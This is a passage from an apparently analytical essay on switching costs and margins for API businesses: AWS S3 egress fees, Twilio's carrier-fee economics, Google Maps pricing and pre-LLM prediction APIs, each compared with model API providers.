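For most customers, the fee for moving data out is a small part of the cost of leaving, though it is the most visible obstacle. The CMA multiplied the amount of data each UK customer stored by the list price of moving it out. For the average customer, moving everything once would cost no more than 5% of annual cloud spending in each of three years, the length of a typical contract. The smallest customers of AWS and Microsoft would pay a larger share than average. The estimate ignores discounts, so it is too high for some large customers. It also assumes that data moves only once, so it is too low for anyone who has to keep data synchronised between two clouds during the switch.

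The gap between S3's and R2's prices also suggests that the fee is only part of the explanation. Keeping a terabyte in S3 and never downloading it costs $8 a month more than keeping it in R2. The $81 cost of leaving, spread over three years, comes to $2.25 a month. The other $5.75 must reflect the work of moving, a preference for Amazon, or a bill too small for anyone to question.

The transfer fee matters more to customers who want to use two clouds together, because they pay it repeatedly. One customer in Appendix O said it paid ten times as much in transfer fees to run across clouds as it would pay to leave outright.

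The fee also steers customers towards Amazon's other services. AWS does not charge for moving data from S3 to the servers it rents out in the same region. A company that reads a terabyte from S3 every month therefore pays no transfer fee if it processes the data on those servers, but pays $81 a month if it uses another provider's. A rival's servers have to be $81 a month cheaper to match Amazon's total price. One customer stored so much data in AWS that transfer fees ruled out an outside backup service. It described itself as "locked into" Amazon's own, which lacked features it wanted.

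Hogg and Bulla consider this kind of bundling a bigger problem than the cost of leaving. They point to the cloud companies' software marketplaces, where customers get larger discounts the more they buy. The CMA was less worried about the related practice of giving discounts to customers who commit to a level of spending, because it found that rivals could profitably compete against these discounts.

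Access controls are harder to move than files. An S3 customer sets rules for who may read or change each bucket, often in AWS's identity and access management (IAM) system, which also controls access to the customer's servers and databases. A rival can copy S3's PUT and GET requests without copying IAM, so a customer who leaves has to rewrite and test the rules. A mistake could expose private files or stop an application from working.

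This sort of work takes up much of a large migration. In the CMA's *Appendix N*, a supermarket said its simplest applications would take more than a month to move and the most complex could take over a year. A financial institution expected a switch to take 12 months and occupy about 1,000 employees. Both estimates were for whole applications, and moving an archive of old files would be much easier.

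Amazon also has a long record of not losing files. How-To Geek's *AWS S3 Pricing Explained* notes that S3 keeps data in three separate data centres. Amazon designs S3 to lose no more than one object in 100 billion per year, so a customer with ten million files would expect to lose one every 10,000 years. Cloudflare and Backblaze advertise the same target. Customers can't test this figure themselves, so a buyer with irreplaceable files has to look at the provider's history, and Amazon's is 16 years longer than R2's.

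This record is the closest thing S3 has to the "quality" in the commodity argument. The rest of Amazon's advantage fits better with what Azoulay and colleagues call complementary assets, or with high switching costs. Scale is another advantage, since the CMA found that larger cloud providers have lower average costs. It also found that customers care about the range of services when choosing a provider, which helps explain why new customers keep coming to Amazon.

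### What the EU Data Act changes

The EU Data Act limits what cloud providers can charge a customer for leaving. Since January 2024 they have had to charge no more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they must charge nothing. In March 2024 AWS went further than the first rule and began waiving the data transfer fee for departing customers worldwide. Google had announced a similar waiver in January, and Microsoft followed a week after AWS.

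To qualify for a waiver, AWS customers had to get approval in advance, move everything out of their account or at least out of a whole service, and finish within 60 days. Hogg and Bulla doubt that the waivers make much practical difference, because companies move data slowly and usually want to move only part of it. The CMA also thought 60 days was too short for many customers. In March 2026 AWS agreed to give UK customers 180 days, as the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) records. It also agreed to charge them no more than cost for moving data between clouds they use side by side.

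An EU customer doesn't pay the $81 in the table when moving the terabyte to a new provider. A company still pays it when visitors to its website download that much data, because the ban covers only switching charges.

*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 AWS and Microsoft had also begun to connect their data centres directly to those of rivals, starting with Google. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds. In November it asked developers how they use identity and access management (IAM) and how easily they can switch between cloud services, according to *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (EconoTimes, 2026). The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching, at least to a degree.

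### Why model APIs are different

An S3 customer who adds a terabyte every month has 12 terabytes to move after a year and 60 after five, so leaving gets harder the longer they stay. A plain model call leaves almost no data with the provider. A company that has used a model to draft ten million email replies already has the emails and drafts on its own computers, so it has no more to retrieve than a company that has drafted ten. The main exceptions are customers who let the provider store their files or conversations.

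Using two providers at once is also easier with models than with storage. A company can send half of its emails to OpenAI and half to Anthropic at little extra cost. If it split its files between two storage providers, it would have to decide which files go where, and pay transfer fees or keep second copies whenever a program needed files from both.

Model providers, however, may have more room to differ in quality than storage providers do. Any working storage service returns exactly the bytes it received, so for most customers the quality gap Δ consists of differences in speed and reliability. Models also differ in the answers they give. Amazon's success shows that a company can keep a high margin even after others copy its interface, if leaving is expensive for customers and the company has many connected services to sell. A provider that sells only model calls has neither advantage, so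 it would need a larger Δ or lower costs to do as well.

Cloud companies' hold on their customers could still help sell some models. Amazon now offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, where customers can buy them under an existing contract and control access through IAM. Hogg and Bulla warn that cloud companies could bundle models through marketplace discounts or exclusive access. In 2025 the CMA found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, but it expected that role to grow.

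## Twilio: an interface to telephone networks

Twilio, a San Francisco company founded in 2008, sells an API for phone calls and text messages. A restaurant's booking software, for example, can use it to text a diner when a table is ready. Telephone companies deliver the message, and Twilio's rivals can buy delivery from the same companies. Twilio is therefore the closest precedent for a business whose main asset was its interface.

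### A text message in a few lines

Before services like Twilio's, a company that wanted its software to send texts usually had to deal with telephone carriers and their specialised systems. With Twilio, a developer writes something like this:

```python
client.messages.create(
    to="+12025550143",
    from_="+12025550167",
    body="Your table is ready."
)
```

To send a message, Twilio checks the customer's account, chooses a route to the recipient's network, hands over the message and charges for it. For a phone call, it fetches instructions from the customer's server in a format called TwiML. The instructions might be to read out a sentence, record the caller or connect another number.

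Twilio owned no physical network, according to its *Form S-1* (2016), filed for a share sale a few months after its stock market listing. Cummings (2016) points out in *Notes from Twilio S-1 IPO Filing* that the company also rented nearly all its computing from Amazon. Twilio's own contribution was software, including the Super Network, a system that analyses past traffic to find cheap and reliable routes. Twilio argued that rivals would find this system harder to replicate as traffic grew.

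Developers could start with a free trial and then pay for each message or minute. By mid-2016 Twilio had more than a million registered developer accounts and just over 30,000 customer accounts that spent at least $5 a month.

### Rivals with compatible formats

Rivals copied Twilio's interface. SignalWire, a company started by the developers of an open-source telephone program, offers an API that accepts requests written for Twilio. Telnyx, which runs its own network, accepts call instructions in a format compatible with Twilio's TwiML. Moving a simple program from Twilio to either company is about as easy as moving one between providers that support S3's interface or OpenAI's chat format.

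Twilio acknowledges in its *Form 10-K* for 2025 that some of its markets have relatively low barriers to entry and that some rivals have lower list prices. It also competes with some of its own suppliers, including regional carriers that sell basic developer tools on top of their networks and some of the intermediaries that connect Twilio to carriers.

Even if a new provider uses a compatible format, a customer that switches has to transfer its phone numbers. In the United States, it also has to register again as a business sender before carriers will accept its texts from ordinary numbers. A rival that copies the format still needs its own connections to carriers in every country its customers want to reach.

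### How carrier fees limit the margin

Twilio reports its dollar-based net expansion, which compares existing customers' spending with what the same customers spent a year earlier. A figure of 108% means that customers who spent $100 a year ago now spend $108 on average, counting those who left as spending nothing. The table combines figures from Twilio's *Annual Report 2016* (2017), the results that Twilio (2022) published for 2020 and 2021, and later accounts.

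| Year | Revenue | Gross margin | Net expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (listing) | $277 million | 57% (adjusted) | 161% |
| 2020 | $1.76 billion | 52% | 137% |
| 2021 | $2.84 billion | 49% | 131% |
| 2025 | $5.07 billion | 49% | 108% |

The 2016 margin, which SiliconANGLE (2017) reported, leaves out costs such as employees' share awards. The 2025 margin was 51% on a similar basis, so the margin fell by about six percentage points in nine years. The net expansion figures are not perfectly comparable either, because until 2020 Twilio excluded large customers who had never committed to a minimum level of spending for 12 months.

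Software companies often have gross margins of 70% to 80%, because serving one more customer costs them little. Twilio pays a carrier for every text it sends, so its costs grow with its sales. In 2025 its revenue rose by $609 million and its payments to network providers rose by $362 million. The increase in payments equalled 59 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, and after other direct costs Twilio kept 33 cents as gross profit.

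Carriers can also raise their fees. A major US carrier did so in June 2025 for texts that businesses send through software, and others followed in January and April 2026. Twilio passes these increases on to its customers without a markup. Suppose it charges 1 cent for a text and pays the carrier half a cent, for a gross margin of 50%. If the carrier adds 0.3 cents, the price becomes 1.3 cents and the cost 0.8 cents. Twilio still earns half a cent, but its margin falls to 38%.

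Futurum Group's *Twilio Q4 FY 2025* puts the extra fees at about $190 million in 2026, enough to cut Twilio's adjusted gross margin by about 1.7 percentage points without reducing its profit in dollars. This matches the pricing rule. Rivals pay the fee too, so when *c* rises for everyone, the highest price Twilio can charge rises by the same amount, and its profit per message stays at Δ + *s*. A falling gross margin is therefore weak evidence that rivals are reducing a reseller's profit. Higher prices can still hurt Twilio if customers send fewer texts or use app notifications instead.

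The fees also make Twilio's growth look faster than it is. In the second quarter of 2026, Twilio (2026) reported revenue growth of 22% but "organic" growth of 17%. It has previously excluded acquisitions and new carrier fees from the organic measure. Its net expansion rate of 116% that quarter was also inflated, since Twilio calculates it from total revenue. When Twilio reported third-quarter results in October, its shares fell 18% in after-hours trading despite record figures. Götz (2026), in *Rekordzahlen reichen nicht*, attributes the fall to a weak forecast for the final quarter.

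### Uber brings in other suppliers

In the last quarter of 2016, Uber accounted for 17% of Twilio's revenue, or about $14 million of the total reported in Twilio's *Q4 Earnings and Full Year 2016 Results* (2017). Uber used Twilio in most places it operated, to connect drivers with riders and send marketing messages to drivers, among other things. In the next quarter, Uber's share fell to 12%, or about $10.5 million.

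In Twilio's *TWLO Q1 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), chief executive Jeff Lawson said Uber had begun choosing suppliers separately for each use and region, weighing price against quality, and planned to move some communication into its own app. Uber had been spending well above the minimum in its contract, so it could cut back without breaching the contract. VentureBeat's *Twilio warns about Uber's waning usage of its platform* (2017) attributes the decision to the cost of the service at Uber's size. Twilio lowered its forecast for the year, and its shares fell by up to 29%, according to Fox Business' *Why Twilio Inc. Plunged 29% Lower Today*.

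Lawson told investors that Uber was an outlier, since few companies spend enough to justify connecting to several suppliers and managing them country by country. A rough calculation supports his claim. Suppose a second supplier charges 10% less, but using it costs the customer $500,000 a year in engineering work. A customer that moves half its traffic must spend more than $10 million a year to save money. Uber was spending at a rate of about $56 million a year and would save $2.3 million after the engineering costs. Twilio's third-largest customer was spending about $7 million and would lose money.

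If a compatible format cut the engineering cost to $100,000, splitting traffic would save money for any customer who spent more than $2 million. It would still make little sense for most of Twilio's customers. The average account spent about $12,600 in 2025, so moving half of its traffic would save $630 a year.

Like Uber, WhatsApp cut its spending on Twilio, from about $9 million in the first quarter of 2016 to $4.4 million a year later. Its share of Twilio's revenue fell from 15% to 5%. WhatsApp had no long-term contract and could leave without notice. Lawson also said that Amazon, another customer, had a policy of using at least two suppliers for everything.

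Smaller customers kept the business growing. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported in August that sales in the quarter after the Uber announcement were 49% higher than a year earlier. Twilio reported that net expansion fell from 161% in 2016 to 128% in 2017, then rose to 140% in 2018. The company also became much less dependent on its ten largest accounts, which provided 25% of revenue in early 2017 and 9% in 2025.

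Most customers who pay by use still have no long-term commitment and can leave without penalty. Their spending is less reliable than the early figures suggested. Net expansion had fallen to 110% by the end of 2022, and Twilio cut about 17% of its staff in February 2023 (Twilio, 2023). Net expansion measures how much customers spend, so the drop could reflect customers sending fewer messages as well as customers moving to rivals.

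### Why Twilio stayed large but earned little

One reading of this history is that Twilio's ease of use won over developers but was not enough to earn it the profits of a software company. Twilio made its first annual profit, $34 million, in 2025, 17 years after its founding. Its operating margin that year was 3%, compared with 37% for AWS in 2024. On this reading, much of what customers paid went to the carriers, and Twilio also had to spend heavily on research and sales to keep growing.

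Alternatively, Twilio may have stayed large because it does work most customers would rather not do themselves. It maintains connections with carriers around the world, holds or is seeking the permissions it needs to operate in many countries, and helps customers comply with rules on business messages. It also blocks a type of fraud in which criminals trigger large numbers of texts to inflate a customer's bill.

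Reliability matters too, because a customer can't log in if the security code never arrives. Twilio said its API was available 99.999% of the time in 2016, which allows for about five minutes of downtime a year. But the 2025 filing mentions disruptions that affected customers for up to several hours.

The second reading explains Twilio's size better. Although rivals copied its interface and charged less, Twilio increased its annual gross profit from roughly $158 million in 2016 to $2.48 billion in 2025. Some of that profit came from outside its telephone business. About a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from subscriptions, mainly for email and for Segment, a customer data service it bought for $3 billion in 2020. These products don't incur carriers' charges for calls and texts, so the margin on Twilio's telephone business is probably below the company's 49% average.

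Twilio's 2025 profit was low partly because its accounts count $600 million of share awards to employees as an expense, although the awards use no cash. The company generated $945 million in cash that year after investing in equipment and software. The share awards are still a cost to shareholders because they dilute existing holdings.

Most of Twilio's advantages over the copies fit Azoulay and colleagues' idea of complementary assets better than the commodity argument. Carrier connections, compliance work and a sales and marketing staff of 2,265 help make a simple API dependable enough for large companies. The Super Network's traffic data is the most likely source of a data advantage, but Twilio's accounts don't show how much extra customers pay for better routing.

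Twilio has also tried to get closer to the networks. In 2021 it bought Zipwhip, which handles texts to toll-free US numbers, for $839 million, and planned to invest at least $500 million in Syniverse, which carries messages between networks. Twilio's share of Syniverse's losses and a write-down of the investment cost it $182 million in 2025, more than its operating profit of $158 million.

### Reselling capacity and training a model

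Twilio and its rivals deliver texts over the same mobile networks, so Twilio can improve the route and the service around it but not the network itself. OpenAI and Anthropic can train better models, so they have more scope than Twilio to increase the quality gap Δ. A model provider can also reduce the cost of each answer, as OpenAI did with its early chat model. Twilio can negotiate with carriers or find cheaper routes, but it can't eliminate the fee for a text through better engineering.

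A model provider, however, has to pay for training before it sells anything. Twilio's gross profit of $2.48 billion in 2025 paid for about $1 billion of research and development and $1.3 billion of sales and administration. Spending another $200 million on training a model would have led to an operating loss. A reseller can stay in business on a margin too low for a company that trains frontier models, so firms that host models they did not train are closer to Twilio's position.

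Large customers can divide their model use among providers, as Uber divided its messages. Some of the obstacles are smaller, because customers don't have to transfer phone numbers or register with carriers. But checking quality is harder, because retesting a program on a new model is much more work than counting the texts that arrive.

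## Google Maps: an interface to costly data

Google sells access to its maps through the Google Maps Platform, a group of APIs that other companies use in their websites and apps. A hotel can use them to show guests its location, and a delivery company can use them to predict when a driver will arrive. Google has to collect the underlying data and keep correcting it. According to the commodity argument, data remains a source of profit for longer than the interface does. If that is right, Google Maps should be one of the clearest examples.

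### What a maps API returns

Google divides its main calls into maps, routes and places. A map call displays a map that visitors can move and zoom. A route call returns directions and a travel time. A place call searches business listings, so a request for pharmacies near a given point returns their names, addresses and opening hours. Another common call, geocoding, turns a street address into a latitude and longitude.

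HERE, Mapbox and TomTom sell similar calls, but mostly in their own formats. A customer who leaves Google usually has to rewrite the part of the program that handles maps, so this case is a weaker test than S3 of what happens once rivals copy a format. Still, a rival can easily build a service that accepts an address or a search for pharmacies. Finding out which pharmacies closed last month is much harder.

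### How Google collects and corrects the data

Google's camera cars photograph streets, and its software reads house numbers and shop signs in the pictures. Satellite and aerial images show new roads and buildings. Business owners update their own listings, and users report mistakes. Phones running Google's software send location data, which reveals a traffic jam when many phones slow down on the same road.

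The cost of building a map depends on how complete it has to be. Waze, an Israeli navigation app, entered the US market with free public data, including road maps from the Census Bureau. It spent less than $20 million in the two years before its US launch, according to Google documents obtained by the House Judiciary Committee, which investigated Google's market power. Waze's drivers supplied live traffic data, and volunteers corrected street names and added businesses. But Google's staff found Waze less accurate in smaller cities and thought its maps lacked detail. Google bought Waze in 2013 for roughly $1 billion. Apple told the committee that it had spent billions of dollars building its own map database.

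Each extra user can improve the map for others, which attracts more users. Google probably gets most of this advantage from its own apps rather than from API customers. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, attributes Google's "unique position" in local search and business listings to the wide consumer use of its services (*Google will stop restricting competition in connection with Google Automotive Services*, 2025). Mapbox has no consumer app and relies on its customers' apps for data from users. Its chief executive, Gundersen, told Congress that whenever Mapbox lost a customer to Google, it also lost data it needed to improve its maps (*House Judiciary Committee Witness Testimony*, 2021).

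### The 2018 price rise

Google first charged heavy users $4 per 1,000 map loads above 25,000 a day. Foursquare, an app for finding places to visit, was among the customers that left, according to Geoawesomeness' *Google introduces new pricing plans for Maps API*. Apple was also replacing Google's maps on the iPhone. In June 2012 Google cut the fee to 50 cents and said that only the top 0.35% of sites would have to pay (Google, 2012).

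Six years later Google raised the price far above the level it had abandoned. From 16 July 2018 it charged $7 per 1,000 loads instead of 50 cents (Maps Marker Pro, *Google Maps increases prices with July 16th 2018*). It also replaced the 25,000 free loads a day with a $200 monthly credit, enough for about 28,000 loads a month. Google (2018) told developers that their existing code would still work, so customers paid 14 times as much per load for the same interface.

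In March 2025 Google replaced the credit with a free allowance for each product and introduced larger volume discounts. The table applies the list prices to three websites that show an interactive map, assuming a 30-day month. The $5.60 rate for loads above 100,000 under the 2018 tariff comes from Alliance Interactive's *Switching to Mapbox*.

| Map loads per day | Monthly bill before July 2018 | After July 2018 | December 2026 |
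|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $0 | $0 | $119 |
| 20,000 | $0 | $3,300 | $3,290 |
| 100,000 | $1,125 | $16,740 | $9,170 |

Wright (2018) reports in *Google Maps API change hits company pockets* that Metlink, which runs public transport information in Wellington, New Zealand, expected its monthly Google Maps bill to rise from US$1,000 to US$30,000. Its website made about two million calls a month. If these had all been map loads, the new list price would have been about $11,100, so the estimate probably included more expensive calls, such as place searches. Metlink was still negotiating and may have ended up paying less.

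Metlink had about a month's notice and was preparing for Wellington's biggest public transport changes in 30 years, due the day before the new prices took effect. It told the NZ Herald that switching to another service would also have significant web development costs. With more warning, it could have made the switch as part of its normal development work. Auckland's transport agency avoided the increase because it already used a service based on OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain.

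### Who left and who stayed

Most customers had little reason to leave in 2018. Google expected the monthly credit to cover 98% of them, according to GamesBeat's *Google Maps Platform arrives with pay-as-you-go billing, free support, and Cloud requirement*. A site with 20,000 loads a day, however, could save a lot by switching. Alliance Interactive listed Mapbox at 50 cents per 1,000 map views after the first 50,000 each month. At that rate, the site would have paid Mapbox $275 a month instead of Google's $3,300, and would have recovered the cost of a $20,000 rewrite in about seven months.

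The evidence about developers leaving Google Maps is thin. MapTiler, which sells maps based on OpenStreetMap, said in *Developers seek an alternative to Maps API after Google increased the price* (2018) that its user numbers rose after the announcement. But MapTiler had an interest in saying so, and a developer who opens an account may never move a live website. Niceboard, which makes software for job boards, did move its address suggestions to Mapbox, as it describes in *Here's Why we Switched from Google Places to Mapbox* (2021). Mapbox had close to $100 million in annual recurring revenue by 2021, so there was a substantial market outside Google.

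Other customers stayed and spent more. The transport department of New South Wales signed a three-year Google Maps contract worth A$1.39 million in 2017 and later signed one for A$6 million, according to iTnews' *Google data now a $6 million deal for NSW Transport*. The later contract covered more roads, so higher prices were not the only reason for the increase. One company told the House Judiciary Committee that Google had over 90% of the market for maps sold to businesses. Google declined to give the committee its own figure.

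Uber, which had split its messages between Twilio and other suppliers, told investors in 2019 that no mapping service except Google's could support its business in every market where it operated. It had paid Google $58 million for maps from 2016 to 2018. Companies tend to stress their dependence on suppliers when warning investors about risks, as Uber was doing. Still, Uber had the money and engineers to use several map suppliers, so its statement is good evidence that Google's coverage was better.

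Google's contract terms also kept customers from leaving. They banned customers from using its main map services alongside another company's map, so a developer could not show Google's business listings on a Mapbox map. The committee found that several major companies had moved entirely to Google because of this rule, even though they preferred another provider's maps. Gundersen said some had spent months dismantling what they had built with Mapbox.

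The ban mattered because Google's advantage is larger in listings than in basic maps. At December 2026 prices, a site with 100,000 map loads and 10,000 business searches a month pays Google $630 for the maps and $160 for the searches. Without the ban, the site could keep buying searches from Google and get its maps elsewhere. The ban therefore let Google use its hard-to-replace listings to protect sales of its more easily replaced maps. Google agreed in 2025 to lift the ban for customers with a billing address in the European Economic Area.

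### Did the higher price last?

The first paid rate for interactive maps on Google's price list was still $7 per 1,000 loads in December 2026. The largest customers pay only 53 cents per 1,000 for loads above five million a month, close to the rate before 2018. Google doesn't report profits for its maps business, so its margin is unknown. But its costs are unlikely to have risen 14-fold in July 2018, as its price did, and the increase suggests that it had previously charged much less than the *c* + Δ + *s* that customers would tolerate.

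Prices in India also suggest a gap between price and cost. Google's *Pricing effective August 1, 2024* sets the Indian rate for the same maps at $2.10 per 1,000. The rate is probably 70% lower because Indian customers can't or won't pay as much. Sending a map to a phone in Mumbai is unlikely to cost that much less than sending one to a phone in Madrid.

### When more data stops helping

Economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright study data-enabled learning, in which a company uses data from its customers to improve its product. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, they argue that people usually overestimate the advantage this gives. The advantage lasts only if extra data keeps adding value and rivals can't obtain equivalent data elsewhere.

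Extra data can quickly lose its value in traffic estimates. Suppose individual drivers' speeds on a road typically differ from the average by 20%. The typical error in an estimate of the average speed is then 20% divided by the square root of the number of phones observed. On a busy motorway, a leader with 100 phones has an error of 2% and a rival with 25 has an error of 4%, a difference few drivers would notice. On a quiet road, the leader might have four phones and the rival one. Their errors are then 10% and 20%, so the same fourfold advantage in data makes a more visible difference.

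Listings also go out of date. If a tenth of business listings change each year, a copy that nobody updates will be 27% out of date after three years, so a rival can't rely on copying Google's listings once. But Google's old data loses value too, so a large archive gives it little protection. Google's advantage depends on receiving more new information than its rivals do, and a competitor with as many active users could catch up fairly quickly.

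*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) also distinguishes learning across users from learning about a single user. When one driver's phone reveals a traffic jam, every other driver benefits, which increases the quality gap Δ even for new customers. When Google learns where a driver lives, only that driver benefits. This second kind works more like a switching cost, because it gives Google no advantage with new customers.

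Google's data meets the two conditions to different degrees. Rivals can get the layout of most roads from governments or OpenStreetMap, and they don't need Google's volume of traffic data to spot a jam on a motorway. Up-to-date business listings and good coverage of quiet areas are harder to get.

### Google's rivals pool their data

Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and the Dutch mapping company TomTom founded the Overture Maps Foundation in 2022 to build a shared set of map data that anyone can use. Members compete on the products they build with it. Overture works against Hagiu and Wright's second condition by giving Google's rivals another source for the data.

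Much of the work is matching records. Two companies may list the same café under slightly different names and place it on opposite sides of the street. Overture gives each place, road and boundary a permanent identifier, so a company can attach its own reviews or delivery times to the right one.

Overture had 455 million address records by October 2025 (Overture Maps Foundation, 2025). It reached 50 members in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2024. Meta, TomTom, Tripadvisor and Uber now contribute signals of recent activity, such as reviews, foot traffic, pickups and drop-offs (Overture Maps Foundation, 2026). A restaurant that suddenly has no visitors, for example, may have closed. In June 2026, Overture used such signals to update its records of which US businesses were still operating.

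Microsoft says Overture's data improved its address accuracy by several percentage points and cut the time to develop new map features from months to weeks. Uber, which earlier depended on Google, is also a member, though it can contribute to Overture and still buy Google's maps.

Overture has not yet shown that its business listings match Google's. The June update covered only the United States, and the foundation publishes its data in periodic releases, which can't replace live traffic data. A company that wants to show a map also has to build a service on the data or buy one from a firm such as TomTom. Overture may have contributed to Google's discounts for large customers in 2025, but it has not forced down the $7 list price.

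### Why training text is easier to replace

Google Maps supports the claim that data can protect a company for longer than an interface can. Training data may not protect a model provider as well, because much of the text used to train language models is public and stays useful for longer than map data. A good explanation of algebra from 2015 is still useful for teaching, whereas a restaurant listed that year may have closed.

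The difference also affects copying through the API. At Google's list prices, looking up the coordinates of 455 million addresses in one month would cost about $180,000, far less than the billions Apple spent on its map. Google's terms forbid customers from building such a database, and the copy would start to go out of date immediately. A model's answers can stay useful for training a rival's model for much longer.

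Model providers have some data that resembles Google's, in that their users' corrections and conversations are private and new ones arrive every day. This data could give a provider a lasting advantage if each new batch still improved its model in ways that rivals could not achieve by other means. For facts about places, however, a model doesn't need training on the latest data. Google sells map lookups for AI models at $7 to $14 per 1,000, before volume discounts, so a model trained last year can still look up whether a pharmacy is open today.

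## Image, speech and translation APIs before large language models

From about 2015, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and specialists such as Clarifai sold APIs that ran a trained model on a customer's picture, recording or text. A photo library could use one to tag pictures, and a shop could use another to sort favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. These prediction APIs are closer to today's language model APIs than storage, text-message or map APIs are, because customers paid for a model's answers. The answers were also short enough to mark right or wrong, so researchers could measure the quality gap between providers directly.

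### A label and a confidence score

A typical call sent one input, such as a photograph of a face, and returned a label, such as "happy", with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Customers paid per call, and in 2020 Google charged $15 for 10,000 images.

Rival providers had little need to copy each other's formats. Google's replies had their own structure, while Everypixel, a small image-tagging company, returned a simple list of names and values. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reduced every provider's replies to a label and a score. A customer could do this with a short piece of code for each provider. Matching vocabularies took more work, since one service might tag a picture "sofa" and another "couch".

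### Accuracy from 2020 to 2022

HAPI, short for History of APIs, is a set of 1,761,417 records of what these services returned between 2020 and 2022. It covers six tasks:

- recognising spoken commands
- judging whether a review is favourable
- reading emotions from faces
- tagging the objects in a picture
- reading text in photographs
- finding names of people and places in a text

For each task, the researchers sent the same public test sets to three providers, then sent them again one or two years later. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

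| Test set | Provider | Price per 10,000 calls | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | Google | $60 | 30.1 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
| | Microsoft | $41 | 82.7 | 81.1 | 78.3 |
| | IBM | $25 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| Emotions in faces | Google | $15 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| | Microsoft | $10 | 81.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| | Face++ | $5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| English film reviews | Google | $2.50 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
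| | Amazon | $0.75 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| | Baidu | $3.50–$3.70 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Chinese takeaway reviews | Google | $2.50 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| | Amazon | $0.75 | 82.4 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| | Baidu | $3.50–$3.70 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

Higher prices did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Google's APIs for faces and spoken digits were the most expensive and the least accurate. The best provider also depended on the customer's data. Baidu was the most accurate on Chinese reviews but barely better than chance on English ones.

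Some services got worse. Microsoft made 88 more mistakes on the same 2,000 spoken digits in 2022 than in 2020. Everypixel's accuracy on a large set of everyday photographs fell by more than 20%, which put it behind Google. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of provider and test set.

Many of an API's answers could change even when its accuracy stayed almost the same. Amazon's API changed about 10% of its verdicts on the film reviews, while its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Since a review could only be favourable or unfavourable, each changed verdict either corrected a mistake or introduced one. The update must have introduced mistakes in roughly 5.5% of the reviews and corrected them in about 4.5%. A customer who had built special handling for the old mistakes would have had to redo that work.

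Confidence scores also changed. Between 2020 and 2021, Microsoft's average confidence on the spoken digits rose by about 32 percentage points where its answer stayed the same, although its overall accuracy fell slightly. Google's confidence on spoken commands dropped on all four test sets while its accuracy rose. Such changes disrupt any rule based on a fixed score. If a company has a person check every answer below 90%, an answer that used to score 65% and now scores 97% is no longer checked. The changes don't prove that calibration got worse, because an underconfident service should become more confident.

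### Why prices did not fall

None of the 18 list prices in HAPI fell between 2020 and 2022, even though a price war seemed likely. Each task had at least three sellers, customers could compare their replies, and switching required rewriting little code. Two prices rose slightly, possibly because of exchange rates, since both were charged by Chinese companies.

Most customers may have had too little to gain from switching. A company that analysed 100,000 faces a month would have paid Google $150 and Microsoft $100. If switching required $5,000 of engineering work, the $50 monthly saving would have taken more than eight years to cover it. Microsoft's greater accuracy was a better reason to switch, but customers had to run a test to discover it. Some customers probably bought Google's service because they already had a Google cloud account, which would fit Azoulay and colleagues' explanation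 better than the commodity argument.

Free models were already competing with the paid ones. An open-source speech model got 60% of the spoken digits right, more than Google in any of the three years. A free emotion model scored 77% on the faces, ahead of Google and Face++, but this may overstate the free model's accuracy because its developers had trained it on pictures from the same collection as the test set.

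### FrugalML: paying for a second opinion

A customer could use more than one provider. *FrugalML* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2020) describes a method that tries a cheap service first and pays for an expensive one only when the cheap service's answer looks doubtful. Engineers call this a cascade.

1. The customer labels a sample of data by hand and sends it to every service. In the experiments, 3,000 examples were enough.
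2. FrugalML uses the results to estimate how accurate each service is for each label and confidence score.
3. It selects a service to answer first, a minimum score for each label, and a service to call when the score is too low. Its aim is the highest expected accuracy within the customer's budget.
4. The customer's program sends each new input to the cheap service. If the score reaches the minimum for that label, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise it calls the other service and uses that answer instead.

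The minimum score varies by label because a service can be reliable for some labels and not others. On the faces, the program accepted "surprise" at a score of 0.86 but required 0.93 for "happy". If the minimum had been 0.86 for both, the program would have accepted a wrong "happy", while a minimum of 0.93 would have made it pay to check a correct "surprise".

If the cheap service costs *p*₁ per call, the expensive one costs *p*₂, and the program passes on a share *q* of the inputs, the average cost is *p*₁ + *q* × *p*₂. This is cheaper than always using the expensive service only if *q* is below 1 − *p*₁/*p*₂. With Face++ at $5 and Microsoft at $10 per 10,000 faces, the program would have to pass on fewer than half to save money. The researchers usually did better by starting with a free model. In their main example, it handled 55% of the faces. Sending the other 45% to Microsoft would have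 cost $4.50 for every 10,000 faces processed.

The next table compares the cost of the most accurate single service with the cost of a cascade that matched its accuracy, again per 10,000 calls.

| Test set | Best single service | Cascade | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, larger set | $41 | $3.90 | 90% |
| Emotions in faces | $10 | $3.30 | 67% |
| Chinese takeaway reviews | $3.50 | $1.40 | 60% |
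| Spoken digits, smaller set | $41 | $23 | 44% |
| English film reviews | $2.50 | $1.90 | 24% |

The cascade cut costs by at least half on seven of the twelve test sets. Chen and colleagues think the 90% saving was possible because the free speech model's scores closely tracked its accuracy. The free tool for English reviews followed fixed rules, and its scores were probably less reliable. Cascades could also be more accurate than any single service, by more than five percentage points on one set of faces, because the services made different mistakes.

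The savings do not account for the cost of labelling the sample. If labelling takes ten seconds per face and costs $60 an hour, 3,000 labels cost $500. A company that saves $6.70 per 10,000 faces has to process about 750,000 faces to recover the $500. Cascades therefore suited large customers best, much as using several telephone suppliers suited Uber but not most of Twilio's customers.

### Who gains from reliable confidence

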